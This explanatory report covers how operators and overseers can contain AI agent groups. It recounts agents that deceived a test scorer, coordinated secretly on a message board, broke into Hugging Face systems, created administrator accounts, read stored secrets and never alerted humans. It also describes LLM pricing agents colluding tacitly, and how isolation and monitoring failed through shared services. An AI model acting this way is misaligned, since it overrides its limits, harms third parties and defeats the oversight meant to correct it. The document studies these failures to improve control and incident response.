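An operator can limit how far anything spreads by giving each agent, or each small team, its own login, storage and network access. For example, dividing 1,200 agents into 60 separate groups of 20 reduces the number of possible directed links from 1,438,800 to 22,800, and one agent's discovery can reach at most 19 others. The operator can do this without first detecting a conspiracy or knowing who would lead it.

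Division does not stop several groups from making the same discovery. If each of the 60 groups has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw on a given day, there is a 45% chance that at least one will find it that day. About 20 agents would then know of it instead of 1,200, but 20 are still enough to do harm, since one agent alone made the first intrusion into Hugging Face's servers.

The groups must also actually be separate. OpenAI had meant to isolate every agent in July, but they all used the same package repository. The company now concludes that blocking direct internet access is not enough when agents can reach shared services, cloud systems or private network connections that lead further. It is moving its riskier tests into virtual machines, simulated computers that restrict access to the real computer underneath. One set of network limits applies to each sandbox, and an independent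 set applies to the group of computers that runs the sandboxes.

If each of the two sets fails against one attack in 100 and the failures are unrelated, both fail against one in 10,000. But if both depend on the same faulty program, the second set adds almost nothing. OpenAI has not published a test of the new design against agents like those of July.

The main drawback is the loss of useful collaboration. In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, private stores ended all joint success. That is a good result if the operator didn't want the agents to work together, but a complete failure if it did. Separate groups may also repeat one another's work, and each needs its own copy of shared files.

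An operator can lessen this drawback by allowing one channel that it monitors and blocking the rest. OpenAI's official collaboration tool could serve as that channel. But the company believes that training with the tool led its models to improvise channels elsewhere, so allowing collaboration may also encourage agents to collaborate without authorisation. OpenAI plans to train agents to resist manipulation through channels they can't verify, but it has not yet reported results.

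### Adding agents that change the group's behaviour

A responder could place new agents in the group to influence the others instead of cutting links. In *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026) calculated how many such agents, which they call bots, it takes to make cooperation spread.

In the main version of the model, every member of a network has the same number of neighbours, k. An ordinary member either cooperates, which lowers its own payoff by c and raises a neighbour's by b, or defects, which does neither. Ordinary members tend to copy neighbours who are doing well. The bots occupy random positions and never change their rule. Neutral bots have no effect on anyone's payoff, while reciprocating bots cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

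When the benefit is less than k times the cost, defectors outnumber cooperators in the long run unless bots are present. With reciprocating bots, cooperators become the majority of ordinary members once the bots' share of the network exceeds

p* = (kc/b − 1) / (k − 1)

If every member has four neighbours and the cost c is half the benefit b, the threshold share p* is (2 − 1)/3, or one third. The threshold for neutral bots is p* divided by c/b, or two thirds.

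Adding bots increases cooperation only up to a point. Fu and colleagues simulated a network of 800 members with four neighbours each, in which cooperating cost about 29% of the benefit. The formulas give thresholds of about 5% for reciprocating bots and 17% for neutral ones, but cooperation was highest when bots made up 40 to 50% of the network. Up to that share, bots keep defectors from exploiting cooperators, but adding more breaks up the clusters in which cooperators support one another.

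These results come from conditions very different from those in a hostile group. The agents of July 2026 already cooperated very well, and the problem was what they cooperated on. Bots that protect cooperation might have made that group stronger. Filling the network with them would not break up the group either, because in the model the share of cooperators then falls back towards half but not below it. A responder would need bots that undermine cooperation, which Fu and colleagues did not study.

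The model also leaves out much of what the July agents could do, such as ignore a bot, exclude it or ask for proof of identity. It predicts a long-run balance, which the researchers measured over four billion simulation steps, so it doesn't show what would happen within three days. To make up 40% of a group with 1,200 existing members, a responder would also have to add 800 bots. Fu and colleagues again found a threshold and a best share in simulations where language models controlled the bots, but the ordinary members were not language models.

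Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, experimented on groups made up entirely of language-model agents. They repeatedly paired the agents and asked each to choose a name from a list, rewarding both if they chose the same one. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, yet the whole population settled on one name. The researchers then introduced a committed minority of agents that always chose the same alternative name. Once this minority passed a critical size, the rest of the population switched to that name. The critical size varied with the model and the names involved.

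This is closer to July's agents, but the choice of name was much easier to change, because one name was as good as another and an agent lost nothing by switching once enough partners had. The July agents believed that deceiving the scorer was their only way to pass, so a few dissenters would have had to argue them out of it. A single objection did sometimes change a plan, as with the vetoed email to a dataset's owner, but in that case the sender had asked for permission first. The one agent known to have refused to join the attack did not stop the others.

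Adding agents could also make an attack worse. Nearly all the agents active on the board during the attack joined it, so new agents running on a similar model might well have joined too. Investigators would also have to separate the new agents' messages from the evidence. For now, adding agents is an idea to research, but a poor choice in an emergency.

### Stopping every agent that runs a given model

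Shutting down a whole model stops the group, no matter which agents lead it, if every member runs on that model and the operator can find every copy. Neither condition is easy to meet. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint, a version saved during training, that it had missed because little work used it.

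Some of the July agents ran on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found 122 Sol transcripts that mentioned the board, more than twice the number of agents that posted there in its first three hours. If OpenAI had stopped only the research model, enough agents might have remained to continue. But stopping Sol everywhere would have cut off paying customers who had nothing to do with the incident.

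OpenAI avoided this choice by stopping the test. Halting every agent on one task is less disruptive than halting a model, but it misses agents that do the same thing on other tasks. The first notes in May came from agents working on spreadsheets and protein data, so a ban on security tests would not have affected them. OpenAI is now building tools that let responders halt work by job type, agent type or test.

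Stopping agents does not undo what they have set up. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down six groups of programs that agents had started. Agents had also opened public entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet. The accounts, programs and entry points could all have outlasted the agents, and OpenAI had to rebuild much of the affected system.

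The developer also loses the use of the model, though OpenAI could reverse this because it encrypted the research model instead of deleting it. The effects of the wider slowdown are harder to measure. In late August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that the company was still pausing some model work and had delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices.

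### How fast the response was in July 2026

The table shows the main steps, with times in UTC. The time of the first message on the board comes from METR, and most of the other times come from OpenAI.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents scanning the internal network, and staff on call advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July, 19:50 | Responders open a security incident after Artifactory fails |
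| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt Artifactory comes online |
| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent posts the first message on the main board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | An agent obtains internal data from Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool flags unusual activity connected with Artifactory |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test runs |
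| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack, blocks new runs of the test and cuts the sandboxes' network access |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work on the research model's family has stopped |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a further checkpoint |

The alert that led to the shutdown came about eleven days after the board began and six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Hugging Face's defenders, not OpenAI's, cut the agents off. By 19 July, stopping the agents could still protect OpenAI but was too late to protect Hugging Face.

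The advice of 27 June looks like the clearest missed chance, but stopping that run would not have been enough by itself, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI started on or after 7 July. A stop in June would have helped only if staff had used the time to understand the board and remove the conditions for it. The outage in early July forced a pause, but OpenAI used it to repair the server and then restarted the tests with the same model and the same impossible tasks.

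Once the new board existed, OpenAI had about 54 hours before an agent obtained data from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's credentials were on the board 26 minutes later. That afternoon, agents began running commands on a Hugging Face machine, and OpenAI calculates that they gained administrator-level access across several Hugging Face systems less than 13 hours later.

The response was also slow on OpenAI's own systems, where five and a half hours passed between the alert on 19 July and the first steps to stop the runs. The timeline shows that at 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

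If staff had applied OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts, they would have paused the agents by about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But half an hour would have been too long on 11 July, when the stolen credentials reached the board in 26 minutes. At that stage, only an automatic stop, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges, would have been quick enough. OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test if the staff on call don't answer quickly.

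The company is also defining which events staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who has the authority to stop work. Under such a policy, the staff who recognised the message board on 27 June would have had to escalate it, even if they saw no reason to stop the run.

### When stopping is worth the cost

A responder rarely knows whether a suspicious group will do harm. A simple rule is to stop it when

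p × L > C

A responder should stop the group if p is greater than C/L, where p is the probability that the group will cause harm if it continues, C is the cost of stopping it, and L is the loss that stopping would avert. For example, if stopping a test would cost $1 million in wasted computing and delayed work but avert a $50 million loss, the threshold is 2%.

With a threshold this low, most stops will look like mistakes afterwards. At exactly 2%, fifty stops cost $50 million and on average avert one $50 million loss. In the other 49 cases, nothing would have happened. A company that judges its responders by how often they were right would teach them to wait too long.

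A less reliable alarm lowers p. Suppose 31% of alarms are correct, as in the earlier example of a detector watching 10,000 agents. If one in ten real groups would do serious harm, p is 3.1% and the responder should stop the test. If only 4% of alarms are correct, p is 0.4%, and stopping every time would cost more money than it saved.

A doubtful alarm can still justify a cheaper step. If cutting the agents' internet access for an hour costs $20,000 and would avert the same $50 million loss, the threshold falls to 0.04%. The responder could do this after either kind of alarm and use the hour to investigate. Cutting internet access would not prevent harm inside the operator's own systems, so L is often smaller for a partial measure than for a full stop.

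Investigating first can also be better than stopping the group at once, but only if harm is unlikely to come quickly. Suppose p is 3%, and an hour's investigation would show for certain whether the group is dangerous. If there is a 0.1% chance of the harm occurring during that hour, waiting has an expected cost of $50,000. The 3% chance of then having to spend $1 million to stop the group adds about $30,000. The total of $80,000 is far below the $1 million cost of stopping it immediately. But if a dangerous group would do its damage within the hour, waiting has an expected cost of $1.5 million, and the responder should stop the group first.

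The result also depends on whose losses count. Much of the damage in July fell on Hugging Face, while OpenAI would have paid for stopping its own test. If a developer would bear only $5 million of a $50 million loss and ignores the rest, it will set its threshold at 20% instead of 2%.

No one has published the real figures for 27 June, so we can't use the rule to work out exactly what the staff should have done. But the run was an internal test that no customers depended on, and its agents were scanning a network they should not have been scanning. The loss from a pause would probably have been small compared with the possible damage, so even a small probability of that damage would have justified pausing.

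Stopping agents early can destroy evidence. An agent's temporary files and running programs may disappear when its environment closes, and investigators can no longer watch what it would have done next. Responders can save much of this by freezing and copying the environments before shutting them down. But waiting can give agents time to delete or alter evidence. METR found no agent that succeeded in deleting messages by 13 July, but by 19 July agents had administrator rights over the system that held the board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the copy it studied, but it could not rule this out.

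A responder who stops a group early also learns less about how it works. Ten hours after the July board opened, the agent that would become its main coordinator had only just arrived, so stopping the group then would have taught investigators little about how that agent led. This matters most to a responder who plans to remove particular agents and so must know which ones are important. A responder who can stop the whole population can act without knowing this.

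A developer with full records can also work out much of the structure afterwards, as METR did from transcripts and messages, so it has little reason to let a dangerous group continue just to watch it. An outside platform that sees only posts and their times has more to gain from watching, because it may have no other way to find the accounts it has missed. If it removes the 50 accounts it knows about, the others may change their behaviour before it can link them to the group.

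## Who can monitor agents that belong to different owners?

OpenAI ran all the agents in the July 2026 incident, so one company could search their records and stop every run. Nobody can do that when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose four shops sell kettles through an online marketplace, and each uses an AI agent to set its price. Each shop can read its own agent's instructions and plans, but sees only the other three shops' prices. The marketplace sees every price and sale but none of the plans. The network provider can tell that the agents are contacting the marketplace, though encryption usually hides what they send.

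*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. In the first, one organisation governs every agent, as OpenAI did. In the second, several organisations accept common rules, as sellers in a marketplace do. In the third, agents meet on the open internet, where no one has authority over all of them. In the second and third, a company can have complete records of its own agents and still miss a harmful pattern that they are part of.

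### How prices can rise without a message

The four shops' agents can push up the price of kettles without exchanging messages. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulated a market with four sellers whose products cost 1 to supply. If each seller chose its best price given the others' prices, all four would charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each per round. If they acted as a monopoly, they would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 each.

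When every seller charges the monopoly price of 2.05, each is tempted to undercut the others. A seller that drops to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 in that round, up from 0.20. But if the others then match it, each earns only about 0.12 per round. The undercutter gains 0.14 in the first round and loses 0.08 in each later one, so it is worse off after two rounds of matched prices. An agent that expects this has a reason to keep its price high, and it needs only its rivals' past prices to expect it. Economists call sustaining high prices in this way tacit collusion.

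Lee told each agent to maximise its long-run profit and showed it the last 20 rounds of prices. The agents could not send messages. They ran on the cheapest models from four companies, in 11 combinations. Each combination had 20 runs of 200 rounds, and the table shows six of them. In the last column, 0% is the profit sellers would make under competition and 100% is the monopoly profit.

| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
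|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers' result is negative because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost too many customers.

Idowu and colleagues, who map human measures against collusion onto AI agents, suggest using different models to make collusion harder. Lee found limited support for this. Markets with mixed models were not significantly less collusive overall than markets with one model. The market with one seller of each kind looked much more competitive, but the difference was not statistically significant after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that mixing a larger and a smaller model can strengthen collusion, because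 the larger one sets a high price and the smaller one follows.

Language-model sellers do not always keep prices high. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), buyers and sellers both made offers, and sellers that could not exchange messages stopped asking for more than the competitive price after the first ten rounds. Prices also depend on how a company sets up its agent. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept prices high when they chose a price every round from a full history that included rivals' prices. Agents that received a summary and updated a set of price probabilities only every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive level when they faced agents with the same setup. An auditor who checked only the model and its instructions could therefore miss what keeps prices high.

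Evidence also comes from a real market. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations that adopted automatic pricing software, which did not use language models. Reid and colleagues report that margins rose by roughly 36% in areas with two or three competing stations. Lee adds that in areas with two stations, margins rose only after both had adopted the software. This comparison is stronger evidence than high prices alone because it shows that the rise depended on both rivals using the software.

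### What each observer could establish

In Lee's experiment, a shop could have searched its own agent's notes for words such as "collude" and "collusion", which appeared in 34% of the notes by DeepSeek agents, 23% of those by Gemini agents and 21% of those by Claude agents. But the DeepSeek agents described their prices as tacit collusion even in runs where prices settled near the competitive level. The GPT agents used such words in only 0.1% of their notes, although customers in the all-GPT markets paid the highest average price. A shop that relied on these words could therefore have suspected harmless pricing and overlooked harmful pricing.

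The marketplace would also have had trouble detecting collusion. Sellers often settled on the same price to the cent, whether that price was high or low, so identical prices did not reveal collusion. The price level would be more informative, but to judge it the marketplace would need to know the sellers' costs, as Lee did. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers stayed at their very high opening price of 3.00 and earned less than half what they would have earned under competition. An observer could have mistaken this shared error for a successful cartel.

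The network provider would have learned nothing about collusion, because the shops' agents sent one another no messages.

Researchers who control the whole market can also test whether an agent's reasoning affects prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes how Fish and colleagues reset completed simulations to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war, and ran the simulations again. Prices were significantly higher than in the original runs, so this kind of reasoning helped to raise them. No one can rewind a real market, but a shop could run a similar test on its own agent in a simulation.

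### Joining the records

The table lists the main proposals for closing these gaps.

| Remedy | What it would add | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers tied to an owner | Which agents answer to the same company or person | In early commercial use for payments |
| Common logging formats | Both sides of a deal or dispute | Proposed |
| Compulsory sharing of monitoring data | Plans and alerts that owners might otherwise keep to themselves | Proposed |
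| Market-wide screens | Suspicious patterns in prices or bids | In use against human cartels |
| Independent overseers | Breaches of published rules, with penalties | Simulation with two sellers |
| Leniency for those who report | Evidence from inside the group | In use against human cartels |
| Automatic halts | Time to investigate, but no new evidence | In use on stock exchanges |

Identifiers are most useful when one owner pretends to be many. If 200 agents praise the same seller, identifiers would show whether they have 200 owners or one. They would help little in the kettle market, where everyone already knows that the four agents belong to four shops.

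Reid and colleagues point out that a limited version already exists. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. But no widely trusted body issues identities to agents on the open internet. Cancelling an identity is also difficult, because those who check it may not learn that it has been cancelled. Identities that expire quickly would reduce this problem, but they don't suit agents that run for a long time.

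Common logs would let an investigator combine two companies' records. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on computer equipment. The company lowers the limit to $10,000 partway through the negotiation, but the agent, which checked its limit only at the start, agrees to pay more than that. The seller's log would show an ordinary sale, and only the buyer's log would show that the limit had changed.

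The logs also need common definitions, since a field labelled "authorised" can mean different things to different companies. Reid and colleagues propose that each company cryptographically sign its own entries, which would show who vouched for them but not whether they were true. Idowu and colleagues suggest that the logs cover messages, actions such as bids, and everything agents read from or write to shared memory.

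A seller that finds signs of collusion in its own agent's plans has little reason to report them, because it profits from the higher prices. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that marketplaces require sellers to monitor their agents, share the results, and withdraw any agent that shows signs of collusion. The marketplace's own price checks might catch collusion that a seller's monitor missed, but Lee's results suggest that both checks could fail.

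### Screens, overseers and penalties

Authorities already screen whole markets for human cartels. Idowu and colleagues report that electricity regulators routinely search bids for signs of collusion, such as unusually similar prices. In public procurement, programs trained on past cartel cases can pick out suspicious bids, and some screens still work when only part of the group colludes. But few cases of collusion between AI agents have been proven, so a screen for them would have few real examples to train on. It would also have to rule out common causes that can make agents act alike without colluding.

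*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of an independent overseer. In a simulated market, two agents acting as sellers decided how much of each product to supply, and could collude by leaving some products to each other. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, and a written ban in the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. It fell to 5.6% (five runs) when a program outside the agents compared public market results with published rules, imposed penalties and kept a permanent log.

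Garra also found that warning AI sellers lowered prices less than changing their incentives did. He simulated a market with two sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1. A warning in their instructions lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Charging the sellers for the damages they could expect to pay brought prices close to that level, and adding a third seller that set its prices at random lowered them further. Garra calls this evidence preliminary. The problem was also fairly mild, since prices were only moderately high to begin with.

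Both experiments suggest that language-model agents respond to penalties that reduce their profits. But each market had only two original sellers, and neither could leave and return under a new name. A real overseer would also catch only some of the collusion, so penalties would have to be larger. Suppose a seller gains $100 by overcharging and must pay $300 if caught. If the chance of being caught is 25%, the expected penalty is $75, so overcharging is still profitable. Raising the chance to 40% increases the expected penalty to $120, which is more than the seller gains.

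Leniency programmes offer lighter penalties to the first member of a cartel to confess. The European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. Idowu and colleagues describe Banerjee's proposal for a similar scheme for pricing agents. If an agent cut its price and the others retaliated, the market operator would compensate it for the lost revenue. Each agent would then have a reason to cut its price first, and if prices fell to the competitive level straight away, the operator would never have to pay.

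Leniency may work less well when the agents themselves must report. Idowu and colleagues point out that an agent can learn to keep prices high without representing this as collusion, so it has nothing to confess. In July, agents that knew they were breaking rules still did not alert a human in any transcript METR found. Offering leniency to the owners seems more promising, because they hold the logs and would have to pay the fines.

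A marketplace could automatically suspend agents whose prices moved together suspiciously, which could limit the damage while someone investigates. Automatic halts suit a sudden crash better than a slow rise in prices, where waiting a day for a human to check would do little harm. A halt across several marketplaces would be much harder. According to Reid and colleagues, no single operator can impose one, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted other companies' business.

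### Objections to shared monitoring

Companies may object that their agents' plans contain trade secrets. Some checks can avoid revealing them. For example, an agent can use cryptography to prove that it has enough money for a purchase without showing its bank balance. But an investigator who wants to know why an agent raised its price may need to read the plan itself.

Shared data could even help sellers collude, since tacit collusion depends on knowing what rivals charge. In 2016 the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing price rises they had not committed to, because the announcements let them signal their intentions to each other. Detailed records should therefore go to an overseer and not to other sellers. Idowu and colleagues also suggest giving agents only delayed or averaged information about their rivals.

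An overseer with everyone's records would have a great deal of power. It could learn which companies deal with each other, and if it were a marketplace that also sells its own products, it could use rivals' data against them. Idowu and colleagues recommend separating the overseer from the operator, adding outside audits and rotating the people or programs that do the monitoring. Logs could also stay with their owners and be combined only after an alarm. But some patterns are visible only in the combined data, so the alarm might never go off. Reid and colleagues describe methods for finding such patterns without one central record, but these are at an early stage.

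Agents outside the scheme are a bigger problem on the open internet than in a marketplace. A marketplace can refuse agents without an identifier, although some may pose as human customers. On the open internet, people can run agents on their own computers, and no one can make them register those agents. Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat unknown agents as untrusted. This protects the companies that follow the advice, but it does not reveal how many unknown agents there are or what they are doing together.

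A seller could also falsely accuse a rival to get it suspended. Idowu and colleagues suggest matching the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak sign would lead only to closer monitoring, an audit that found more could lead to limits on communication, and only strong evidence would justify a penalty. This should protect most innocent sellers, but if checking reports takes a lot of resources, a flood of false ones could still overwhelm the overseer.

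The most basic objection is that human law relies on deterring people, who can't discard their identity. If a marketplace bans an agent, its developer can change it slightly and bring it back as a new one. The usual reply is to punish the owner, who remains after the agent is gone. That seems right, but it leaves open which owner to punish. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents tended to set the high prices, while DeepSeek agents charged slightly less and made more profit. A fine for leading the price rise would fall on a different company from a fine for profiting most.

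### What the law requires

Competition law deals with coordination between companies, but Lee notes that it generally requires an agreement. Four agents that watch one another's prices and never undercut each other may not have made such an agreement. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because "collusion" has a specific meaning in law. Reid and colleagues leave it to lawyers and regulators to decide how existing rules apply to agents.

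The main AI laws in force in October 2026 focus on individual systems and their developers. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to record and report serious incidents. But the Act defines a serious incident as a fault in an AI system that leads to harms such as death or serious damage to property. A price rise caused by four agents that each worked as intended would probably not qualify. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate these general-purpose models. The Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but this requirement does not apply yet.

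Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report certain critical safety incidents involving their models, usually within 15 days. Neither law requires the owners of different agents to combine their logs or monitor the whole population of agents.

Outside investigators still depend largely on developers' consent. OpenAI set the terms on which METR studied the July incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to record every such incident and let independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. Those researchers could run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They would also examine whether copies of a model had colluded.

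By May 2026, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Under METR's proposal, each investigation would start from one developer's models and records. If agents from several companies caused harm together, investigators would need access to all of those companies, which no law in force guarantees.
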